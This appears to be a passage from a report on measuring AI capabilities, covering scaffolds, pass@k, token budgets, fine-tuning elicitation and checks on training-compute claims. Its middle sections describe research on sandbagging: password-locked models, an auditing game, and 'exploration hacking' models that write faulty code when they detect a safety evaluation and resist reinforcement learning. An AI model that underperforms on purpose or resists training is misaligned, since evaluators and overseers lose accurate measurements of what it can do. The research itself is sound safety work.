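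ARC Prize now reports scores from both scaffolds. The Standard scores compare models using the same bare interface, while the Provider Adapter scores measure how well Astra plays with features that any developer can switch on. Since capability means performance under the best conditions someone could realistically provide, the Provider Adapter scores are closer to Astra's capability on these games.

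Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. When both used the Standard harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large but about 37 points smaller than the mixed comparison suggested. OpenAI's comparison of Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2% also mixes harnesses, and it compares results on public games with results on unpublished ones.

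Adding tools changes the test more than either of these scaffolds does. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The human players ARC Prize tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so these results are not comparable with theirs.

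### When better-known scaffolds do not help

In February 2026 METR tested whether models have longer measured time horizons in their developers' own scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

METR judged the differences by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the time horizons for each sample. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what one would expect from two equally good scaffolds. Codex did better than Triframe in 14.5%, which somewhat favours Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

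METR also looked at tasks on which the commercial scaffolds had done much worse than its own. On some of them, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs. Other failures came from the agents themselves. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept to a plan after discovering that its solution was poor, and GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. METR points out that people normally use these products interactively and check the work as it proceeds, whereas in its tests the agent works alone.

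The comparison slightly favours METR's scaffolds. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so Claude Code and Codex were each compared with the stronger of METR's two scaffolds for that model. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may suit Codex better, although it doubts that switching to GPT-5-Codex would have more than doubled the time horizon. The lack of a significant difference is evidence against a large hidden gain from Claude Code or Codex, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

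*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested models on unsolved mathematics problems using a scaffold with helper agents, a persistent memory and an offline library of 476,000 papers. An earlier benchmark of open conjectures had found that neither that type of scaffold nor the library improved accuracy over a basic ReAct agent. Adamczewski and Bloom included both in case future models could make better use of them.

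A likely reason for the difference from ARC-AGI-3 is that METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well, while the Standard harness removed something OpenAI's models had learned to rely on. Removing a serious handicap can multiply a score, but replacing one adequate scaffold with another may hardly change it, although this too varies by model.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured this variation more systematically. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace, an independent researcher, preregistered the study by publishing his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. He ran five models with each of three scaffolds, three times per question, on 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next.

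One scaffold was ReAct. In another, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model makes a plan, carries it out with tools, and judges the answer, returning to the plan if the answer is inadequate. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without access to tools and then follows it in a fresh conversation.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of the five models, 28 points on the harder questions, where it scored 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but Opus is the most capable of the three Anthropic models.

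Three defects limit what the study can show:

- *Incomplete runs.* Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and all the missing ones involved Anthropic's models. Most failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library could not read. The 28-point gap leaves those runs out. Counting them as wrong answers cuts it to 14 points.
- *Unequal tools.* ReAct had a full web browser but no text editor. The other two scaffolds had a text editor and a web search tool. A difference between ReAct and either of them could come from the tools rather than the structure.
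- *Reasoning off.* Starace had planned to enable the models' extended reasoning but left it off to control the cost. An explicit planning stage may help less when a model already plans in its private reasoning, so the gaps could be different under normal use.

The true effect of the missing runs probably lies between the estimates from the two ways of counting them. Many of the errors arose after the software had removed earlier web addresses from the model's record, which happens in long runs. The affected questions may therefore have been harder than average, in which case leaving them out overstates the performance of the two structured scaffolds. Counting them all as failures penalises those scaffolds for a fault in Anthropic's service.

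Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, so comparing them partly avoids the problem of unequal tools. The table gives accuracy on the harder questions, calculated from Starace's counts excluding the runs that hit the error code. Its last column compares only the two scaffolds with the same tools.

| Model | ReAct (%) | Planner-Actor-Rater (%) | Planner-then-executor (%) | Gap with equal tools (points) |
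|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 4 |

The gap for Opus almost disappears when the tools are equal. Much of its headline 28-point gain may therefore come from the change of tools, so the gain can't be used to measure the effect of structure alone. But Haiku, the smallest Anthropic model, still shows a gap of 26 points, and 25 on the easier questions. No scaffold was best for every model. Haiku did much worse with planner-then-executor, while Gemini did better.

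The scaffold can also change how models rank. Opus scores 21 points below GPT-5.5 with ReAct but 6 points above it with Planner-Actor-Rater. That lead becomes an 8-point deficit if the missing runs count as wrong. A reader who saw only one of these comparisons could mistake an effect of the scaffold or the treatment of errors for a difference between the models. Starace recommends trying at least one alternative scaffold, which would reveal when a ranking depends on that choice.

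### Counting several attempts

When the test-time budget allows several attempts at a task, evaluators can turn them into a score in more than one way, and the methods measure different things.

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and testers usually make more than k attempts at each task to estimate it precisely. If the model makes n attempts and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

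pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of sets of k attempts that contain no success. Suppose M makes ten attempts at a task and three succeed. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, 21 contain only failures. Pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

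The formula with combinations gives an unbiased estimate if the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions. Putting the observed success rate of 30% into the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 83% for five attempts. This shortcut is too low on average, because chance errors in the estimate of p do not cancel out after the tester raises 1 − p to the fifth power.

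The average score on single attempts is not enough to calculate pass@k for a whole test. Suppose one model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both score 50% on single attempts. With two attempts per task, the first model still scores 50% and the second scores 75%.

In majority voting, the model also answers several times, but the tester marks only the most common answer. Suppose M has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Over five attempts, pass@5 is 83%, but the right answer wins the vote only 16% of the time. If the chance of a right answer rises to 70%, pass@5 is almost 100% and the right answer wins the vote 84% of the time. Voting therefore helps when the right answer is the model's most common one, and hurts when the model keeps making the same mistake.

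The right measure depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer system knows when an attempt has worked, so pass@k is relevant to the risk. A patient given five different diagnoses usually can't tell which is correct, so the score on single attempts or majority voting is more informative than pass@5. The International Network asks evaluators to state which method they used, since a reader can't tell this from the percentage alone.

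### Seeing whether a test stopped too early

Larger budgets usually help, but the gain per dollar tends to shrink. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that raising the o3 preview's score on ARC-AGI-1 from 76% to 88% took 172 times as much compute. That is more than seven doublings of compute, with a gain of roughly 1.6 points per doubling.

A graph of score against tokens can show whether the model was still making progress when the budget ran out, which a single score does not. To draw it, the tester runs every task once with a large token limit and records how many tokens each successful run used. For any smaller limit, the tester counts any run that had not finished by then as a failure.

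Suppose M attempts 20 tasks with a limit of 8 million tokens. If it has solved 6 tasks by 2 million tokens, 9 by 4 million, 10 by 6 million and still 10 by 8 million, the graph has levelled off, and a larger budget would probably add little. If the counts are 3, 6, 8 and 11, the graph is still rising at the end, and the score of 55% depends on the budget as well as the model. A sudden jump just before the limit is also a warning sign, because an agent about to run out of tokens may submit whatever it has.

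METR drew such a graph when it compared scaffolds, because Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct. Opus 4.5 had a limit of 8 million tokens in both scaffolds, and its graph for Claude Code did not clearly level off, so METR repeated the measurement with a limit of 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed, and METR concluded that the smaller limit was probably not what had held Claude Code back.

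Repeating the test with a larger limit is more reliable than extending the graph by eye, because agents that can see their remaining budget may work differently when they have more of it. A flat graph can also mislead if the scaffold is at fault. More spending does not make up for a scaffold that keeps making the model start over. In the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, Astra's most expensive run cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, while its cheapest cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%.

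### Fixed-budget scores and best results

Results on unsolved mathematical problems can depend heavily on the budget. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing the questions posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult ones still open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

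Because of a mistake, this test also shows how Astra performed with a somewhat larger budget than planned. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used Sol's, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's unsuccessful attempts therefore ran until they had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by excluding one solution that had cost $405. The costs give a rough budget curve, with no problems solved at $200, two at $300 and three at $545, so Astra was still making progress when the planned budget ran out.

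The correction is imperfect because Astra had access to its remaining budget. When it had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 remaining. With the true figures, it might have worked faster or chosen a different approach. Any budget curve derived from a single run has the same weakness if the agent has access to its limit.

Epoch AI and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets or changes to the scaffold. Across all attempts, including the original run, Astra solved five problems:

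| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All ten successful attempts at problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and all four at the other problems cost more. Repeating the original test would therefore probably have given the same 3%. Most of the extra solutions seem to have required larger budgets and some luck, since two of the three additional problems were solved in only one of three attempts. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

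Budgets and scaffolds varied between attempts, so the table does not provide a proper pass@k score. Only Astra had the extra attempts, so its 5 out of 68 is not comparable with the other models' zero. Epoch AI therefore keeps 3% as Astra's official score in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per problem solved, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, or about $10,000 per problem solved.

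The all-attempts result is nevertheless better evidence of what Astra can do, because Lean checks every proof and a success on the fourth attempt is as valid as one on the first. The fixed-budget score is better for comparing models and for estimating how often an attempt will succeed at a given price.

Neither result sets an upper limit on what AI systems can do with these problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October 2026. Many came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI does not count OpenAI's solutions towards any model's score, because OpenAI produced them outside the benchmark's protocol, but they show that AI systems had exceeded the 3% within two months.

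## Fine-tuning a model to find what prompting misses

Prompts, scaffolds and budgets all leave the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts its weights, and a few examples of a task can bring out an ability that no prompt had reached. To use fine-tuning as a measurement, a tester would:

1. collect correct worked answers to tasks like those in the test, and set some of the tasks aside
2. score model M on the tasks set aside, using the best prompt available
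3. train M briefly on the other worked answers, which makes it more likely to produce answers like them
4. score M again on the tasks set aside, and compare the two scores.

Suppose M scores 30% with the best prompt and 70% after training on 20 worked answers. On a 200-task final test, chance cannot explain the 40-point gap, so the prompted score was a poor guide to what M could do after very little training. The gap does not show whether M already had the ability or learned it from the 20 answers. A small gap is also ambiguous, because the training may have failed to bring out an ability M has.

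Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open model, but a tester needs the developer's help to fine-tune a closed one. The tester also needs good worked answers to train the model on. If good answers are easier to recognise than to write, the tester can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the tasks, a scorer marks the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

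### Testing the method on abilities hidden on purpose

Nobody knows the true capability of an ordinary model, so a tester cannot tell how much of it a method has recovered. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the score with the password to measure how much there was to find.

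In their terms, a capability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know any reasonable prompt that brings it out. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability, for example by including a French-English dictionary in a translation test.

The main experiments covered writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When answers were long, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because the letter of a correct option contains much less information than a whole program. Demonstrations from one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password, but demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had not locked recovered little of the hidden performance.

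Poor demonstrations were a more serious problem. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own hidden ability, however many demonstrations they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions from tests like Anthropic's on Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability to write code and explain faults in it. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution for training to reinforce.

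A password is a simple lock, and the researchers had specially trained the models in most of the hidden abilities, which may have made those abilities easier to recover. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the number of demonstrations was still small.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) repeated this kind of test with a tougher lock based on circuit-breaking, a training technique that disrupts the model's internal activity on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both the ordinary password-locked models and the new ones, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability hidden by the new lock. The study recommends fine-tuning whenever testers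 have the necessary access, and its results suggest that combining methods works better than using one.

However, fine-tuning does not always work best. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with these two kinds of lock. The table gives results for the better of two prompting methods, the better of two ordinary kinds of fine-tuning, and a new method that trains only selected attention heads, which are small components that relate the words of a text to one another.

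| Locked model | Best prompting (%) | Best ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Selected heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base, password | 57.8 | 39.2 | 52.3 |
| Mistral instruct, password | 51.4 | 21.5 | 51.6 |
| Mistral base, circuit-breaking | 60.8 | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Mistral instruct, circuit-breaking | 28.1 | 34.0 | 39.2 |

Prompting beat ordinary fine-tuning on three of the four, possibly because the fine-tuning used too few demonstrations. In a related experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues compared runs that used four and sixteen demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to unlock multiple-choice answers. Whatever the reason, a tester who relied on fine-tuning alone would have put the second model at 21.5% when a prompt could get 51.4%. Trying both and taking the higher score is safer.

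To choose the heads, Niyigaba and colleagues gave four unmodified models the same 400 MMLU questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They recorded how closely the activity of each pair of heads varied together, kept the strongest quarter of these links, and sorted the heads into groups by four different methods. The share of possible links that ran within groups fell during sandbagging in all 16 combinations of model and method, by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Rewording the honest instructions changed this share by at most 0.24 points. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random heads did on average, and lowered honest scores by at most 1.25 points.

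The new method's results also varied less between runs. Qwen3-32B scored 27% on MMLU when it had an incentive to fail. Full fine-tuning raised this to 64% on average, with a spread of 19 points between runs, while training the selected heads raised it to 70%, with a spread of about 1 point. Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 73%. In these prompted experiments, the method also starts from a comparison with honest answers, and a tester who can already get honest answers has little need of it. The locked models are a more realistic test because the researchers chose the heads for those models without using the password.

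### Estimating what untried prompts could do

A tester can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so someone may later find a better one. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined whether fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what such a prompt would achieve. The researchers used 65 versions of one model, all trained to suppress a kind of hazardous knowledge, and compared two forms of fine-tuning with five ways of searching for effective prompts.

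The better of the two fine-tuning results matched or beat the best prompt-based result on 64 of the 65 versions. AISI then supplied its own prompt-based methods, which most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 of the 65. The fine-tuned score was therefore usually an upper bound on what the prompts reached, but not a guaranteed one. All 65 versions came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, and share its quirks, so they are weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be.

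### An auditing game for sandbagging

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, an outside evaluator doesn't know beforehand which models are hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) recreated that situation in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study at AISI with partners at Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, some of which were sandbagging, and a blue team had to work out which.

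To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained its password. The difference also had to be statistically significant in a paired comparison over 100 questions. The other models were not allowed to have such a hidden ability, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

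The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts, and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three models that were not sandbagging. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked genuine. The probes flagged a sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them.

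In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. The team found the sandbagger it had missed, because that model's scores rose sharply after a single demonstration. But it classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train on such demonstrations before measuring a capability, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

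The demonstrations have to come from the test on which the model is sandbagging. Training on tasks where the models were not sandbagging did not help, which agrees with what Greenblatt and colleagues found for subjects they had left unlocked. Training the models not to refuse requests did not help either. An evaluator who doesn't know where a model might be sandbagging therefore needs at least one good demonstration for every test.

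The study used only ten models, including five from a practice game, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. It may also make elicitation look too easy, since a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals could be harder to unlock than one with a password. But the blue team's task may have been unusually hard in another way, because the red team had trained the sandbagging directly into the models. If a model had to reason about when to underperform, that reasoning might reveal the sandbagging.

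### Revealing a skill or teaching it

When fine-tuning raises M's score from 30% to 70%, the main objection is that the training may have taught M the skill. The 70% would then be the score of a new model, and M's original score might have been right.

Whether fine-tuning taught M a skill or revealed one it already had matters more when users cannot fine-tune M themselves. If they can reach M only through a chat window, a clever prompt might still reveal an existing skill, but they cannot train M to learn a new one, so the tester of a closed model needs to tell the two cases apart. If M's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it, so a skill that takes little training to teach is part of what people can realistically get from M.

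The amount of training a model needs is a clue to whether fine-tuning taught it a skill or drew out one it already had. A model that already has the skill may only need to learn that the skill is wanted. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", where "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies. One training example shows the model which kind of reply the tester wants, but it could not teach arithmetic to a model that had never learned any.

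Donoway and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement called excess description length (EDL). It estimates how much information, in bits, the model has absorbed from the training examples that also helps it with new ones. The calculation starts with the model's loss on each example, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 25% has a loss of 2 bits, and one that gives it 87% has a loss of 0.2 bits. For n training examples,

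EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first example before training on it, ℓ₂ is its loss on the second before training on that one, and so on. L is the finished model's average loss on new test questions. Each example therefore adds the difference between the model's loss on it at the time and the finished model's average loss on similar questions.

Suppose two models take a multiple-choice test with four options, and both begin by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits. Model A has the skill but has not been using it. After one training example, its loss drops to 0.2 bits and stays there. Model B lacks the skill, and its loss falls by 0.0018 bits with each example until it reaches 0.2 bits after 1,000. The table shows the EDL if training stops after 10, 100 or 1,000 examples.

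| Training examples | A: total EDL (bits) | A: EDL per example | B: total EDL (bits) | B: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.018 | 9.1 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.0018 | 901 | 0.90 |

After 1,000 examples the two models perform equally well, but B has absorbed about 500 times as much information as A. A low total alone does not show that a skill was already present. After 10 examples, for instance, B's total is below A's because B has hardly learned anything. The tester has to compare the total with the improvement in performance and see how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. EDL per example falls steadily when training reveals an existing skill, as with A, but may rise for a while when training teaches a new one, as with B.

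In real training, a model often has to learn the layout of the answers as well as their content. It learns the layout easily at the start, so Donoway and colleagues advise counting only the loss on the answer itself. As a control, the tester can shuffle the answers at random. EDL should then be close to zero, because the training examples no longer help with new questions.

Experiments support the distinction. According to *Bits That Count* (2026), revealing an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform about as well, and a few bits from a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited the number of adjustable parameters instead of the data. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, which have little room to store a new skill, could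 make up as much as half of a pretrained model's shortfall.

The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment that Donoway and colleagues summarise, in which the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill. They first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, then measured how much information it needed for a task that used the skill. It needed 10 to 100 times less information than it did without the earlier training.

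By this standard, M's jump after 20 worked answers looks more like the result of a skill it already had than one it had just learned, although 20 long answers can contain a lot of information. Likewise, a single demonstration is unlikely to have taught the non-sandbagging models in AISI's game much, so their higher scores probably reflect ordinary under-elicitation. They were false alarms for sandbagging, but their original scores may still have been too low.

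EDL has no cut-off between the two cases, and many real skills will be partly present before training. Its value also depends on the training method, so comparisons are fair only when the method is the same. The theory so far covers training on worked answers but not reinforcement learning.

### Models that resist training

A model that can sandbag on a test might also try to sandbag during the training meant to expose it. Reinforcement learning is the more vulnerable method because it can reinforce only what the model tries. If a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts, 97% of batches of 16 attempts contain at least one success. If it deliberately lowers its success rate to 0.1%, only 1.6% of batches do, so training rarely has a success to reinforce.

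Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built models that do this. In one experiment they trained Qwen3-14B to write subtly faulty code whenever it saw a sign of a safety evaluation. It passed about 20% of the test cases when the sign was present and about 65% when it was absent. Reinforcement learning did not restore the lost performance in the most thoroughly trained version, but partly restored it in a version with less of this training. Models that Jang and colleagues had only instructed to underperform on the same coding tasks recovered substantially.

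Training on correct worked answers succeeded where reinforcement learning had failed, because it shows the model the right behaviour and doesn't depend on the model trying it first. Even the most resistant version returned to its normal level of coding after about 100 training steps. However, one of the eight suppression techniques that Che and colleagues tested withstood most of their fine-tuning, though it also damaged the models so much that they struggled to write fluently.

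Jang and colleagues could also detect their resistant models. Given only the code and a short justification, another language model could tell the resistant models' output from that of smaller models that really were less able. This result is more encouraging than that of AISI's game, but the task was easier because they had not trained their models to imitate a particular weaker one.

All these models resisted because researchers had trained them to. Jang and colleagues also examined current frontier models and found that some reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they found this information in their surroundings than when it was in their instructions. But they mostly lacked the tendency to act on such plans. This is evidence that current models can come up with the idea of holding back, but not that any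 of them has resisted real training.

Training on worked answers is therefore the best available response to a model that resists, but someone has to supply the answers. That becomes difficult when the hidden ability exceeds that of any person or trusted model. Jang and colleagues restored the 14-billion-parameter model's coding by training it on the best-performing answers from a 4-billion-parameter model. Greenblatt and colleagues used unfiltered answers from Llama 7B, and their models stayed well short of their hidden level. So weak demonstrators may be good enough for work that a tester can check, such as code with automatic tests, but much less useful where nobody can tell which answers are right.

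## Checking a claimed training run against the available compute

An outsider can test part of a developer's account without running the model. If a company reports that it trained a strong model on a certain number of chips in a certain number of weeks, the outsider can work out whether those chips could have completed the training in that time. This usually involves estimating the training compute twice, once from the size of the model and its training data, and once from the hardware. The two calculations share no inputs, so a large error or a false figure in one tends to produce a mismatch. An outsider also needs the compute estimate to predict the model's performance from scaling laws.

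### Counting the operations a model needs

For language models the standard formula is

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that process each token, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeated text each time. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* shows where the 6 comes from:

1. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and predicts the next one. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations.
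2. In the backward pass, the training software works back through the model's layers to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's input. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds 4 operations.
3. The software then adjusts the parameters, but it does this once for a large batch of tokens, so the cost per token is negligible.

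A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²², operations.

The 6N formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. This omission matters little for most large models. For example, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute for training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 2,448 billion operations per token, and 6N gives 2,430 billion.

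Choosing the wrong N causes much larger errors. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters are divided into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. N is the active count, and using the total instead would overstate the compute by a factor of 18.

### Estimating the same quantity from the chips

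The hardware estimate is

C ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second listed on the manufacturer's data sheet, and utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates the compute used to train iGPT-L, an OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 days of processing on a single V100 chip. At a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

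No large training run gets near its chips' peak speed, because chips sit idle until data arrives from memory or other chips, and the software cannot always divide the work evenly among them. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30% to 50% of the peak. Developers rarely disclose their utilisation, and Epoch AI has estimates for only 22 models in its database, so outsiders usually have to assume a figure.

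Peak speed also depends on the number format. Chips work faster with numbers that use fewer bits, so data sheets list a different peak for each format. When a paper on the medical model MedBERT left out the format, the uncertainty in the model's training compute rose to a factor of about four. For such reasons, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

### DeepSeek-V3 worked through

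DeepSeek disclosed enough about V3 for an outsider to do both calculations. The inputs below come from its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), except for the chip's peak speed, which follows from a statement by Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek that 385 trillion operations a second is 38.94% of the chip's 16-bit peak.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Active parameters per token (N) | 37 billion |
| Pre-training tokens (D) | 14.8 trillion |
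| Pre-training time | 2,664,000 GPU-hours |
| Chips | 2,048 Nvidia H800s |
| 16-bit peak per chip | about 989 trillion operations a second |

The model's active parameter count and training token count give a C of 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 30% to 50% utilisation, 2,664,000 GPU-hours (9.59 billion GPU-seconds) would deliver between 2.8 × 10²⁴ and 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate from the model falls inside that range.

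Dividing the number of operations by the GPU time gives each chip's average speed without assuming a utilisation. To perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 9.59 billion GPU-seconds, each chip had to average 343 trillion operations a second, which is about 35% of the 16-bit peak and ordinary for a large run.

The claimed run also fits comfortably within the hardware's limits, because DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit format that in theory doubles the chip's 16-bit speed. V3's training used only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. The real limit lies somewhere between the 8-bit and 16-bit peaks, since DeepSeek kept some sensitive parts of the calculation in 16 bits or more.

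Zhao and colleagues published more detailed measurements five months later, which are also consistent with the claimed run. They report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days. The GPU-hours in the technical report, spread over 2,048 chips, also come to 54 days. Zhao and colleagues give a speed of 385 trillion operations a second, higher than 343 trillion, because they include the operations used to compare tokens with each other, which raises the count per token from 222 billion to about 250 billion.

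However, all of this evidence comes from DeepSeek. Anyone can confirm the parameter count because the company released the model's weights, but outsiders cannot similarly count the training tokens or GPU-hours. The numbers are also not entirely independent. According to the technical report, each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens would take exactly the reported 2,664,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek may have multiplied a typical speed by the number of tokens instead of adding up the hours it used, in which case the total would miss any time lost to breakdowns.

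### What an impossible claim would look like

Changing one number in DeepSeek's account shows how large a false claim would have to be before the arithmetic exposed it.

| Account of the run | Speed needed per chip (trillion operations a second) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Half the GPU-hours | 685 | 69% | 35% |
| A tenth of the GPU-hours | 3,426 | 346% | 173% |
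| All 671 billion parameters active | 6,213 | 628% | 314% |

The last two accounts are impossible, because each chip would have to exceed its peak speed in either format. If DeepSeek had claimed to train an ordinary 671-billion-parameter model on the same data in the same time, readers could have rejected the claim the same day using simple arithmetic.

Halving the GPU-hours would imply a utilisation of 69%, which would be exceptional in 16-bit arithmetic, but a very well engineered 8-bit run might reach it. A developer could therefore understate its GPU-hours by a factor of two, and the most an outsider could do is ask for an explanation.

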